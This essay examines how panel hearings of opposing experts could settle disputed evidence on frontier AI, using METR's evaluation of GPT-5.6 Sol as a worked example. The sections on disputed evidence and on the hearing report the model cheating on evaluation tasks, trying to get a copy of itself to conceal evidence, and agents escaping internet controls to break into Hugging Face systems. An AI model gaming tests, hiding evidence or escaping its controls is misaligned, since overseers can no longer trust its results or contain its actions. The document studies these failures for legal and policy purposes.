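# Expert panel hearings for disputed evidence on frontier AI safety

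## Disputed evidence about frontier AI and the ways of hearing it

In a panel hearing, opposing experts testify together, topic by topic, and a judge or chair leads the questioning. Lawyers call this concurrent expert evidence or, informally, "hot-tubbing". Australian courts and agencies have the most experience with it. *Using the "Hot Tub"*, a paper by a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, mentions its use in Singapore and growing interest in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The usual method in common-law courts is adversarial testimony, in which each side calls its own expert and the other side's lawyer cross-examines that expert.

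Supporters of panel hearings believe that they help judges with technical disputes. Agencies and legislatures face many such disputes when they weigh conflicting claims about advanced AI. Testing whether the hearings help requires being clear about what AI experts disagree on and what would make one finding better than another.

### The evidence in dispute

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. Evidence about frontier AI goes out of date quickly because the frontier shifts whenever a developer releases a more capable system. The report states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

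Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what a system can do, including dangerous tasks. The research organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. Such a test produces a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

An incident report documents a potentially harmful failure or misuse of an AI system. OpenAI (2026) published one about its own models. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. On the day OpenAI released its 37-page account, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis of the same event, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical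 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A decision-maker may therefore face two long technical accounts of one incident, one of them written by the company whose conduct is at issue.

Risk forecasts estimate what future systems will be able to do and what harm could follow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecast's title puts an "intelligence explosion" (a spiral in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI) in 2027. Bengio and colleagues are less definite, presenting four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that range from stagnation to faster progress than today's.

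No test can check a forecast before its date arrives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore classes forecasts, along with expert assessments and scenario exercises, as "expert-derived" evidence, meaning structured professional judgement used where data are incomplete. According to the paper, the quality of such evidence depends on how diverse the experts are, how transparent their reasoning is and how openly they state their uncertainty. A hearing can probe all three by questioning the experts, which is harder to do with a software test.

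### Four sources of disagreement

Experts who disagree about a piece of AI evidence may be disagreeing for quite different reasons.

Sometimes one side of a dispute has seen facts that the other has not. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received access to the model's raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering) and to OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A critic outside the agreement would have even less information to argue from. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the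 Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds the same imbalance in litigation and traces it to unequal access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure.

Experts who have the same data can still disagree about how to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheats as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours. The same test runs therefore support estimates that differ more than twentyfold, and METR considers none of them robust.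 There is a case for both extreme rules. Counting cheats as failures measures whether the model can do the task as set, while counting them as successes comes closer to measuring what it can achieve by any means, which may matter more to someone worried about break-ins.

A third dispute concerns how well test results predict a model's behaviour in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this mismatch the "evaluation gap" and describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, but tests may also miss a dangerous capability if the model recognises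 that it is being tested or underperforms.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation contains an example of a contested inference. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, including trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this reassuring on balance, because monitoring that catches overt misconduct would probably catch worse tendencies too. Another expert could accept every reported incident and still conclude that monitoring catches only the clumsy cases. METR partly concedes this, saying that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more because the model might have learned to evade detection.

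Finally, people who agree about the facts and the likely consequences may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI set that level, and someone could accept METR's judgment but think the level is far too high. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons, and released the models with extra safeguards. That evidence alone does not settle whether to release a model with safeguards, delay it or not release it at all. The decision also depends on who would bear the harm and how much benefit would make up for it.

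### Which of these a hearing could settle

Disputes over measurement look the easiest to resolve. A chair could ask each expert to state and defend a scoring rule, then give the figure that the opponent's rule produces. On the GPT-5.6 Sol data, competent experts ought to agree on all three estimates within minutes. The remaining question would be which estimate answers the decision-maker's problem, a much smaller dispute than whether the figure is 11 hours or 270.

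Disputes over inference are harder to settle. A hearing can identify the crux, the question whose answer would change an expert's mind, but answering it may take experiments that nobody has run. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what leading optimists and pessimists about AI said on a popular podcast, and found that they differed mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals. Evidence can in principle narrow such disagreements. But the paper also reports that an earlier project, which put small groups of opposing experts through months of structured exchange, produced little convergence. A two-day hearing is unlikely to do better on the long-range questions. However, podcast guests argue for an audience about the fate of humanity, and a narrow dispute over one test of one model may be easier to settle.

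Joint questioning can reveal that an expert relies on material the others have never seen, but it cannot give them access to it. If the chair has no power to order disclosure, the format could even favour the better-informed expert, because nobody else would be able to contradict the testimony. Confidential models and records are therefore a separate obstacle, whatever the format of the hearing.

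Deciding what risk is acceptable is not a matter of expertise, although experts often do it. *Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977) discusses an American proposal for a body in which advocates would argue disputed scientific facts before scientifically trained judges from outside the field concerned. The court would report on the facts without recommending what public authorities should do. A hearing on frontier AI could divide the work the same way, with experts assessing how likely and how bad a harm would be, and an agency or legislature deciding whether to tolerate it. In practice the division is hard to maintain, because a label like "Critical" combines a technical finding with someone's view of what is too dangerous. A careful chair would have to separate the two before questioning the experts.

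### Three ways of hearing experts

In adversarial testimony, each party selects, prepares and pays its own expert. That party's lawyer questions the expert first, and then the opposing lawyer cross-examines the expert to expose errors, bias or gaps. The judge mostly listens. In a lawsuit over GPT-5.6 Sol, one expert might testify to 11.3 hours on Monday and another to 270 hours a week later, and neither would have to answer the other directly. The method ensures that someone with a strong motive looks for the weak points in each opinion. But it also lets the parties seek out experts who will support their case, and experts tend to reach opinions that favour the side that hired them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance.

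A panel hearing brings the same experts together. They usually meet beforehand in an expert conference, without lawyers, and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the hearing they sit side by side, the judge takes the disputed topics in turn, and the experts may question one another before the lawyers conduct a limited cross-examination. STEPS Centre describes the aim as replacing an adversarial process with a co-operative one, and notes that public hearings and inquiries, as well as courts, use the method. However, the parties generally still choose the experts, so any bias in that choice carries over to the hearing. Whether the presence of an informed opponent restrains that bias is an open question.

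A court-appointed expert answers to the court instead of a party. In the United States, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to appoint one, and either side may then cross-examine the expert. Such an appointment takes the choice of expert away from the parties, but it places a great deal of trust in one person. *Concurrent Evidence* (Freckelton, 2021) reproduces a description of the panel hearing in which the judge has several advisers, whom others examine rigorously in public, and "is not confined to the opinion of one advisor". A suitable single expert would be hard to find in frontier AI, where even an independent evaluator like METR may have access to a model only on terms that the developer sets.

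Several bodies in AI policy are called panels but do not hold hearings. The Expert Advisory Panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the report's chair technical feedback on drafts. Under the procedures in a UK government notice, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and it can note dissenting views. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a panel for NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Five to seven reviewers would inspect confidential material behind a safety claim and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether that material was adequate. Academic members could not have taken money from a frontier developer in the previous 24 months. Both designs deal with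 problems that a hearing would also face, but neither makes opposing experts answer each other in front of the person who must decide.

### What accuracy means, and what studies measure instead

A finding is accurate if it matches ground truth, a correct answer that somebody knows independently of the hearing. An experimenter can provide ground truth, for example by giving mock judges a case whose answer is already settled, but real disputes about frontier AI seldom have it. Where no ground truth exists, a finding is accurate to the extent that its confidence fits the evidence. A finding on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would meet this standard if it gave the range and explained how it depends on the treatment of cheating. Stating the time horizon as 11.3 hours without qualification would fail the standard, even if the figure later turned out to be close.

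A decision-maker's confidence is easier to check across many findings whose truth is eventually known. About seven in ten of the claims they gave a 70% chance should turn out true. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which for a single claim is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and misplaced certainty is penalized heavily. Someone who gave 90% to an event that never happened scores 0.81, while someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. One hearing about one model cannot be judged fairly this way, because a sensible 70% claim will be false three times in ten.

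Agreement among the experts does not guarantee accuracy either. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI policy has no established process for forming scientific consensus and recommends lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When its authors cannot agree, the Panel uses standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and may set out the rival interpretations rather than force a common view. A joint statement from an expert conference should treat disagreement the same way, because two experts can settle on a convenient middle figure that neither the data nor their own reasoning supports.

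Many studies of panel hearings don't measure accuracy, usually because other outcomes are far easier to observe. They measure whether the judge found the evidence clearer, whether the hearing took less time or money, whether the parties thought it fair and whether the participants were satisfied. These are worthwhile goals, and fairness is worth having even if the hearing takes longer. But a judge can follow both experts and still believe the wrong one, and a quick, cheap hearing that satisfied everyone may have buried the one objection that mattered without the participants noticing. Clarity comes closest to being a sign of accuracy, because a decision-maker who cannot follow the dispute is partly guessing, but a clear explanation can also make a weak claim persuasive.

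Nobody appears to have published a study of a panel hearing on frontier AI evidence, whether an experiment, a pilot or a court case. Existing research on panel hearings comes from other fields. Butt (2016), in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in U.S. Toxic Harms Cases*, argues for the method in American civil cases, and the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) examines its use in England. This work is relevant to how experts and judges behave when the format changes, and there is no obvious reason why AI experts would behave differently. It is much less relevant to a dispute in which one side controls the model and the forecast at issue can't be checked for years.

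## How a panel hearing runs, step by step

Panel hearings began in Australia. In *Using the "Hot Tub"*, Justice Rares of the Federal Court of Australia credits Justice Lockhart, then president of the country's competition tribunal, with a leading part in introducing them. Justice Rogers held one of the first in a court, in an insurance case in 1985. By 1992 Sir Laurence Street was using the method in arbitrations and had published standard directions for it. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales later used it extensively.

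The method addressed two complaints in New South Wales. Months could pass between the evidence of the claimant's expert and that of the defendant's, and judges thought that many experts were partisan. The Civil Justice Council points out that delay was less of a problem in English courts, which already tended to hear experts in the same discipline one after another, once the experts had met and written a joint statement. In 2009, Sir Rupert Jackson's review of litigation costs nevertheless recommended a trial of the method in England. A two-year pilot began in Manchester in June 2010, limited to cases in which both parties consented. In April 2013 the procedure became paragraph 11 of Practice Direction 35, which supplements the English court rules on experts, and judges could then order a panel over a party's objection.

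### The rules now in force

The English text has changed since 2013. The Civil Justice Council proposed a new draft in 2016, and the civil procedure rule committee approved a revision in 2017, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2017). In the current version, published by the Ministry of Justice, the judge "will" open the discussion and "will" then invite the lawyers' questions, whereas the 2013 text used "may" for both. The 2013 text also stated that a full cross-examination was in general neither necessary nor appropriate. The Council's draft kept that sentence, but the current rule omits it, which gives lawyers who want to test a panel a stronger case for doing so. The Ministry of Justice's *196th Update* amends dozens of practice directions from October 2026, but not this one. The Civil Justice Council has been reviewing its separate guidance on instructing experts, according to the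 Expert Witness Institute, so the advice that accompanies the rule may change.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) contains guidelines on concurrent evidence, and the court's *Practice Notes* page still listed it in late 2025. New South Wales goes further in Supreme Court claims for personal injury damages, where, as Freckelton explains, a panel is the presumed method.

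The US Tax Court, which sits without a jury, has used panels in some valuation disputes, notably under Judge David Laro. Juries make the method harder to use because, as Justice Rares notes, jurors' questions usually have to go through the judge and the lawyers first, which would keep interrupting the discussion. Arbitrators, who call the method "witness conferencing", use it more than English courts do. The Civil Justice Council suggests this is because parties can choose arbitrators with technical training, and because arbitrators who depend on their reputation for future work have a commercial reason to prepare well.

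### Before the hearing

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol can show how each step would apply to AI evidence. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. A regulator decides that GPT-5.6 Sol qualifies, and the developer challenges the decision in court. Dr Reed is the regulator's expert, and Dr Dunn is the developer's. METR's figures are real, but the law, the lawsuit and both experts are invented.

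Each expert first writes a report. The party that pays chooses the expert and frames the questions, but in England the expert must address the report to the court. The report must state the substance of the expert's instructions, identify who carried out any tests, and summarise the range of opinion where experts differ. These duties are meant to expose hidden assumptions. Dr Dunn, who relies on the 11.3-hour estimate, would have to disclose that other ways of treating the cheating give estimates of 71 hours and more than 270 hours. He would also have to explain that METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, each side may then put written questions to the other's expert once, within 28 days of receiving the report.

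None of this reveals how a party found its expert. Justice Rares repeats a story the English judge Sir George Jessel told in 1876 about a case in which his own solicitor consulted 68 experts before finding one who supported the client. The later steps of a panel hearing would not reveal that the other 67 had been consulted.

The experts run the expert conference themselves. In England, lawyers may attend only if the court orders it or if all the parties and experts agree, and even then they should not normally intervene. The Federal Court of Australia's *Draft Instructions for Expert Conferences*, attached to its *Intellectual Property Practice Note*, forbid the experts to show the lawyers drafts of their joint report, even after the meeting.

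The conference is designed to catch false disagreement, where experts reach different answers only because their clients gave them different assumptions. Justice Rares recalls a case in which the experts turned out to agree on everything once each accepted the other's assumptions. Only a question of fact remained, and other witnesses could settle it. But a conference may clear away the side issues and leave the main one. In a land valuation case that he describes, the experts' reports made a pile more than a metre high, and joint reports resolved most of the points in them. The valuers still came to court far apart, with one side putting the value at $20 million to $30 million and the other at little more than $1 million. (Whether conferences make experts' opinions more accurate, as well as closer together, is a separate question.)

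At their meeting, Dr Reed and Dr Dunn could each apply the other's scoring rule to METR's data, and then explain why they prefer different estimates.

Only the experts sign the joint statement. In England, experts do not need their clients' permission to agree on a point, and an expert who significantly changes an opinion must add a note explaining why. These rules protect the court against lawyers rewriting concessions and experts quietly retreating from them. The statement must cover the points agreed and disputed, any further issues, and what could be done to resolve the dispute. Dr Reed and Dr Dunn might produce a statement like this.

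> *Illustration: joint statement of Dr Reed and Dr Dunn*
>
> **Agreed**
>
> 1. METR's test runs support three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon. It is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), about 71 hours if we discard the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.
> 2. A time horizon describes how long the tasks would take a skilled person, not how long the model can keep working.
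> 3. None of the three estimates is robust. The longest tasks in the suite take a person about a day, so the two higher estimates rest on extrapolation.
> 4. The legal threshold of 24 hours falls inside both of the intervals in point 1.
>
> **Disputed**
>
> 5. Dr Reed says a cheat should count as completing a task, because the law is concerned with what the model can bring about by any means. Dr Dunn says it should not, because the cheats relied on flaws in the test and do not show that the model can do the work.
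> 6. Dr Reed thinks the model could have completed many of the affected tasks without cheating. Dr Dunn thinks it cheated mostly where it was going to fail.
>
> **Action that could resolve the dispute**
>
> 7. Someone with access to the model should close the known loopholes, state the rules more clearly and repeat the affected tasks. We would both accept the result on point 6.
>
> **Further issue**
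>
> 8. METR's prompts and task wording may have affected how often the model cheated. We disagree about how much.

Several of these points come from published accounts of the evaluation. METR itself raises the possibility in point 8. The range of task lengths in point 3 comes from Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Without point 2, a judge might picture the model working alone for 270 hours, a misreading that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also corrects.

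Point 4 shows a danger of joint statements. Dr Reed may sign it because both intervals include values above 24 hours, and Dr Dunn because both include values below it. They agree on the arithmetic but draw opposite conclusions from it. The Civil Justice Council warns about this kind of agreement because a judge may think the issue is settled when it isn't.

The next document is the agenda. In England the court may set it, or tell the parties to agree one and submit it for approval. Either way, it should follow the disagreements in the joint statement. Several judges told the Civil Justice Council that they prefer to write the agenda themselves. Agendas written by the parties tend to grow, because lawyers are afraid of omitting a point that later goes against them, or want to give an impressive witness more time in front of the judge. A short agenda also makes it harder for a strong expert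 to dwell on matters that nobody disputes.

> *Illustration: agenda for the panel*
>
> 1. What does each of the three estimates measure, and which of them fits the legal test? (Point 5)
> 2. What would the model probably have achieved under clearer rules and with the loopholes closed? (Points 6 and 8)
> 3. How confident can anyone be that the time horizon is above, or below, 24 hours? (Points 3 and 4)

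The judge has left points 1 and 2 of the joint statement off the agenda because they need no testimony. Point 4 is on the agenda, although both experts signed it, because the two may mean different things by it.

### In the hearing room

The experts take the oath and sit together. The judge controls the seating, which matters because an expert placed at the edge of the room or without space for papers may seem less important. Justice Rares once had seven experts in the jury box with one microphone between them, so that only one could speak at a time. Hearing the experts in a single session is meant to keep the judge from comparing today's answer with a half-remembered one from weeks ago that rested on other assumptions.

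Of the English experts who answered the Civil Justice Council's 2016 survey, 35% had learned only on the day of the hearing that they would testify as a panel. An expert on AI evaluations who had prepared for ordinary cross-examination would probably want more warning, if only to recalculate the figures using the other side's assumptions.

The judge then takes the first topic and asks each expert for a view. Australian practice, as Justice Rares describes it, gives the experts and lawyers more control. The experts first explain the main issues in their own words, and the lawyers then choose the topics for cross-examination. Judges in New South Wales may ask questions to clarify the evidence, but not to cross-examine the experts or challenge what they say. English judges have a wider role. In either country, the judge should give each expert an equal chance to answer, and the Civil Justice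 Council recommends that the experts take turns going first.

Judge-led questioning is meant to catch a judge's misunderstanding before it becomes a finding. It can also reveal that the experts have been answering different questions, as it did in an Australian case about financial advice. When assessing risk, one expert left the client's home out of the investment portfolio and the other included it. The panel discussion showed that one was assessing the risk to all the client's assets, while the other was assessing the risk that the investments would force the client to sell the home. Once both experts recognised this, they generally agreed on the analysis.

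Topic 1 on the GPT-5.6 Sol agenda looks like a dispute of the same kind. The judge could ask Dr Dunn whether the model would exceed 24 hours if the law counted any route to the right answer. Dr Dunn would probably accept that the estimate then rises to more than 270 hours, but add that METR considers this well outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. The judge could then ask Dr Reed what the estimate would be if the law counted only permitted methods, and Dr Reed would have to accept 11.3 hours.

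After that, the judge may invite each expert to comment on the other's answer or question the other directly. In *Streetmap v Google*, an English competition case, Mr Justice Roth let the economists question each other. Judge Grant, who hears building disputes, however, prefers to ask one expert to comment on what the other has said. This step deals with evasive answers that a lawyer may miss but another expert in the same field will recognise.

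Dr Dunn might ask Dr Reed what the model's extraction of hidden source code in one task proves about its ability to write the program. Dr Reed could reply that it proves nothing about that, but a good deal about the model's ability to find weaknesses in a computer system. Dr Reed might then ask whether a cheating attempt proves that the model could not have done the task honestly. Dr Dunn would have to admit that it doesn't, and that 11.3 hours could therefore underestimate what the model can do within the rules. The middle estimate, which discards the cheating attempts, could be too high. If the model cheated mainly on tasks it was about to fail, discarding those attempts removes failures from the record and makes the model look better than it is.

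The lawyers question the experts next, within limits set by the judge. Under the current English rule, they may ask questions to test whether an expert's view is correct, to clarify it, or to bring out something that the judge's questions missed. This stage is needed because a judge who has misread the reports will ask the wrong questions, and two polite experts may not point that out. In practice, lawyers sometimes carry out a full cross-examination after the judge finishes. Between 23% and 33% of respondents in each of the Civil Justice Council's surveys of judges, lawyers and experts reported this, though the surveys drew only 98 replies in all.

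The developer's lawyer might ask Dr Reed whether anyone has shown that the model's tricks work outside METR's test environment. The regulator's lawyer could press Dr Dunn on the upper end of his preferred interval, which at 40 hours is well above the threshold. These questions serve a purpose, because each raises a fact that the other side's expert would rather not dwell on.

Finally, the judge may summarise the experts' positions on the topic and ask them to confirm or correct the summary. On topic 3, the judge might say that the evidence does not reliably show whether the model falls above or below 24 hours. Dr Reed might object that this is true only if cheating does not count as success. Without that correction, the judge could write a finding that Dr Reed never accepted. The panel then moves on to the next topic.

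### The disagreement that remains

By the end of the hearing, the three estimates are no longer in dispute. Topic 1 has largely become a legal question, namely whether "completing" a task includes completing it by forbidden means. The judge must answer it, and the experts' views on it deserve no special weight.

The real technical disagreement is over topic 2, what the model would have achieved without cheating, and neither expert knows the answer. Repeating the tasks with the loopholes closed would help, but only somebody with access to the model can do that. The court could wait for new tests, or it could decide on the existing evidence according to who has the burden of proof. If the law counts only honest completions and the regulator has to prove its case, Dr Dunn's client probably wins, because the best estimate for honest completions is 11.3 hours and the interval around it reaches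 well below 24. If the developer has to prove that the model is under the threshold, an interval that extends to 40 hours is a serious problem for it.

Other evidence may help a little. Besides the time horizon, METR looked at benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model's skills in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. Dr Dunn would want to cite that conclusion, while Dr Reed would want to see the scores. Under Practice Direction 35, an English court can already order a party to provide a document recording information that the other side cannot reasonably obtain, with details of the underlying tests. Whether such an order would be enough for AI evidence is a question about access rather than the format of the hearing.

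The nearest real case in the Civil Justice Council's report, *Streetmap v Google*, points to a similar result. The economists disagreed about how to measure searches for online maps. Mr Justice Roth found that the panel produced a significant measure of agreement on the basic economics, but the two experts remained "very divided" over how to interpret some of the data. One case about map searches is weak evidence for what would happen with AI, though the disputes are similar in that experts share the same data but disagree about what to measure and how to interpret the results.

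### Back-to-back testimony, hybrids and teach-ins

The Civil Justice Council used "concurrent expert evidence" as an umbrella term for several procedures it found in English courts, some of which involve no conversation between experts.

In back-to-back testimony, the experts take the oath together, but lawyers ask the questions. The claimant's expert gives evidence on the first issue and is cross-examined, and the defendant's expert follows at once on the same issue. The court then moves to the next issue. Surveyors' negligence cases and disputes over the condition of rented business premises often run this way. The 2013 version of the English rule did not mention this method, but the current version treats it as an alternative to concurrent evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge would hear both views on cheating within about an hour, and the lawyers would keep control of the questioning.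 However, Dr Dunn and Dr Reed could not question each other, and an exchange of that kind exposed the weaknesses in both their estimates.

The steps above describe judge-led joint examination. The Council treats this as the core meaning of "hot-tubbing", and since the 2017 revision the English rules have used the term "concurrent expert evidence" only for this form.

Hybrids mix the judge's questions with the lawyers'. *Fluor v ZPMC*, a case about the steel piles of an offshore wind farm, had one of the most detailed plans. Each side could choose up to six topics in each of three technical disciplines. For each discipline, the judge planned two hours of joint examination, then four hours of cross-examination, and a final hour and a half in which he would ask the experts to identify the real point in dispute and explain why they disagreed. *Re N*, which concerned life-sustaining treatment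 for a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis, used a different hybrid. Lawyers questioned one medical expert at a time in the witness box, while the other experts could voice disagreement from their seats. The judge treated these interruptions as sworn evidence.

A plan like the one in *Fluor* would suit a major AI case quite well. It opens with an explanation of the dispute, gives the lawyers enough time to examine it in detail, and then returns to the experts for the point they still disagree on. But it would cost more than a simple panel, and a dispute over one test might not justify the expense.

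A teach-in before the hearing covers background knowledge. In a 2016 patent dispute over geophysical surveying, the court appointed a neutral scientific adviser, who spent a day explaining five technical topics to Mr Justice Birss. She did not know the specific issues in the case. The parties stayed away and received copies of her materials afterwards. Judge Waksman suggested a cheaper version in which the parties' own experts teach the judge, with the lawyers present and everything said treated as sworn evidence. The Council wanted the English rule to cover both versions, but the current paragraph 11 mentions neither.

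A judge facing METR's evaluation would benefit from a teach-in on confidence intervals and on how researchers test AI agents. But even a plain account of METR's standard method includes the rule that cheating counts as failure, which is Dr Dunn's position. If the adviser taught the judge in private, Dr Reed would have no chance to object, so a teach-in with both experts present seems safer here.

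### When a panel is the wrong choice

The Civil Justice Council's clearest warning is against using a panel for a serious challenge to an expert's competence, independence or honesty. The expert should face conventional cross-examination on those points, though a panel can still handle the technical issues. A discussion between colleagues is a poor setting for asking who paid for an opinion or whether an expert has the right qualifications, because the other expert may know nothing about it and a judge who raises it risks seeming hostile.

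The Council suggests that a judge consider whether the experts come from similar disciplines and have similar standing, and whether they dislike each other enough to spoil the discussion. Uneven numbers of experts can also cause trouble. In a competition case brought by National Grid, which settled before trial, one expert for the claimant would have faced four for the defendants. The judge needs time to prepare, because leading the questions requires knowing the reports almost as well as a cross-examining lawyer would. The judge may also need a transcript, because it is hard to take notes and ask questions at once. A party without a lawyer may struggle to follow up on the judge's questions, but would probably struggle even more to cross-examine an expert alone.

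Evidence on frontier AI may also be too difficult for a panel hearing. English judges disagree over whether panels suit cutting-edge science, and Justice Rares accepts that panels may not help in patent cases that depend entirely on conflicts within an expert field. He suggests that an assessor, a specialist who sits with the court and advises it, might help the judge more in such cases. However, English assessors do not give oral evidence and the parties cannot question them, so the court would be placing a lot of trust in advice that nobody can challenge openly.

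The METR case could easily raise a credibility issue as well. The regulator's lawyer might argue that OpenAI's review of METR's text makes the evaluation less independent than it looks. METR's denial that the review changed its conclusions would then be tested by ordinary cross-examination of a METR witness. The court should hear that evidence first, because if the challenge succeeded, Dr Reed and Dr Dunn would be debating how to score test runs that the judge no longer fully trusted.

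## What theory predicts about rival advocates and a questioning judge

In a panel hearing, the parties still choose and pay rival experts, but the judge does much of the questioning. Economists have studied both features since the 1980s, usually by comparing an adversarial procedure, in which interested parties supply the evidence, with an inquisitorial one, in which a neutral decision-maker investigates. None of the models below describes a panel hearing or AI evidence, but their assumptions are explicit, so readers can work out which results would carry over to a panel.

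### Why rival advocates might bring out the truth

The simplest models assume that parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a developer has a test result for an AI system on a scale from 1 (dangerous) to 10 (safe) and can prove it. If the regulator assumes the worst when the developer stays silent, the regulator will learn the result whatever it is. A developer with a 10 will disclose it. Silence then implies a 9 at best, so a developer with a 9 will disclose too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower score. The regulator doesn't need a rival expert, but does need to know that the result exists and which decision the developer wants.

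Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sceptical and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. A naive one, who takes silence at face value, does need help. An opponent with the same evidence can provide it by revealing whatever a developer hides, if the two parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two AI companies arguing over whose system is safer might both stay quiet about a weakness their systems share, leaving a naive regulator unaware of it.

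*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two advocates may search harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. In a simple version of the model, evidence may exist on either side of a question. Searching one side costs K and turns up evidence with probability x. The decision-maker changes the status quo only if all the evidence points one way, because evidence on both sides cancels out. The decision-maker cannot observe how hard anyone searched, so pay can depend only on the decision.

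If a single investigator earns a bonus w whenever the decision changes the status quo, then after finding evidence on one side, the investigator hopes to find none on the other, because opposing evidence would cancel the first and the bonus would be lost. Searching one side costs K and finds evidence with probability x, so the expected gain is xw − K from searching one side and 2x(1 − x)w − 2K from searching both. The investigator will search both only if w is at least K/[x(1 − 2x)]. With x at 40% and K at 1, the bonus has to be at least 12.5, and the decision-maker pays 6 on average. Two advocates, who each earn a bonus only when their own side wins, will both search if the bonus is about 4.2. The decision-maker then pays 2 on average, which just covers the two searches. Once x reaches 50%, no bonus of this kind will make the single investigator search both sides.

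The argument is weaker when pay does not depend on the decision. A court-appointed expert normally receives a fee whatever the court decides, so has no financial reason to hide the second finding. But the expert has no financial reason to look hard for it either, so the court has to rely on professional pride and reputation.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares the two procedures. In the model, each party may or may not have evidence, and can withhold it but not falsify it. Shin assumes that an arbitrator who investigates alone is, on average, as well informed as the parties, which removes the most obvious advantage of asking them. He still finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on the right party.

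A much simpler case than Shin's shows how this works. Suppose a developer and its critic are equally likely to be right. The developer has a 90% chance of holding decisive evidence and the critic has a 30% chance, and each produces it only if it helps their own side. If both are silent, the arbitrator should rule against the developer, who would probably have had proof if it were right. The arbitrator then errs only when the developer is right but has no evidence, which happens in 5% of cases. A neutral arbitrator investigating alone, with a 60% chance of finding the evidence (the average of the two parties' chances), would have to guess in the other 40% of cases and would be wrong in 20% of all cases. If both parties also had a 60% chance, the two procedures would tie in this simple case, although the adversarial procedure still does better in Shin's full model. Shin's 1996 working paper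 of the same title attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. This is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

This is a reason to put the burden of proof on frontier AI developers, who usually know most about their own systems. But it works only if the judge knows roughly which party is better informed and can hold that party's silence against it. Silence is weaker evidence against a developer that has a plausible innocent reason for it, such as a duty to protect a customer's data.

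### Evidence that only one side can check

Shin suspected that his result depended on evidence nobody could fake. Vaccari (2021) confirmed this in *Competition in Signaling*. In Vaccari's model, two experts with opposite interests both know the truth, and each reports to a decision-maker choosing between two options. An expert can misreport, but doing so takes effort or harms their reputation, and the effort or harm grows as the report gets further from the truth.

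Every equilibrium of this model includes some misreporting. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, the experts are honest when one option is clearly better, because the lie needed to change the decision would hurt them more than winning would help them. The closer the options are, the less likely the decision-maker is to learn the truth, and neither expert ever reports the truth exactly at the dividing line. An AI system close to a legal threshold is therefore a bad case for relying on rival experts whose claims nobody can check.

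In Vaccari's model, a neutral investigator can do better than the two experts if the investigator is likely enough to obtain a precise enough signal of the truth. This proves that the inquisitorial procedure can outperform the adversarial one, but doesn't estimate how often it would. Still, the model's assumptions favor the adversarial side, since both experts know the truth perfectly and the decision-maker knows less than they do.

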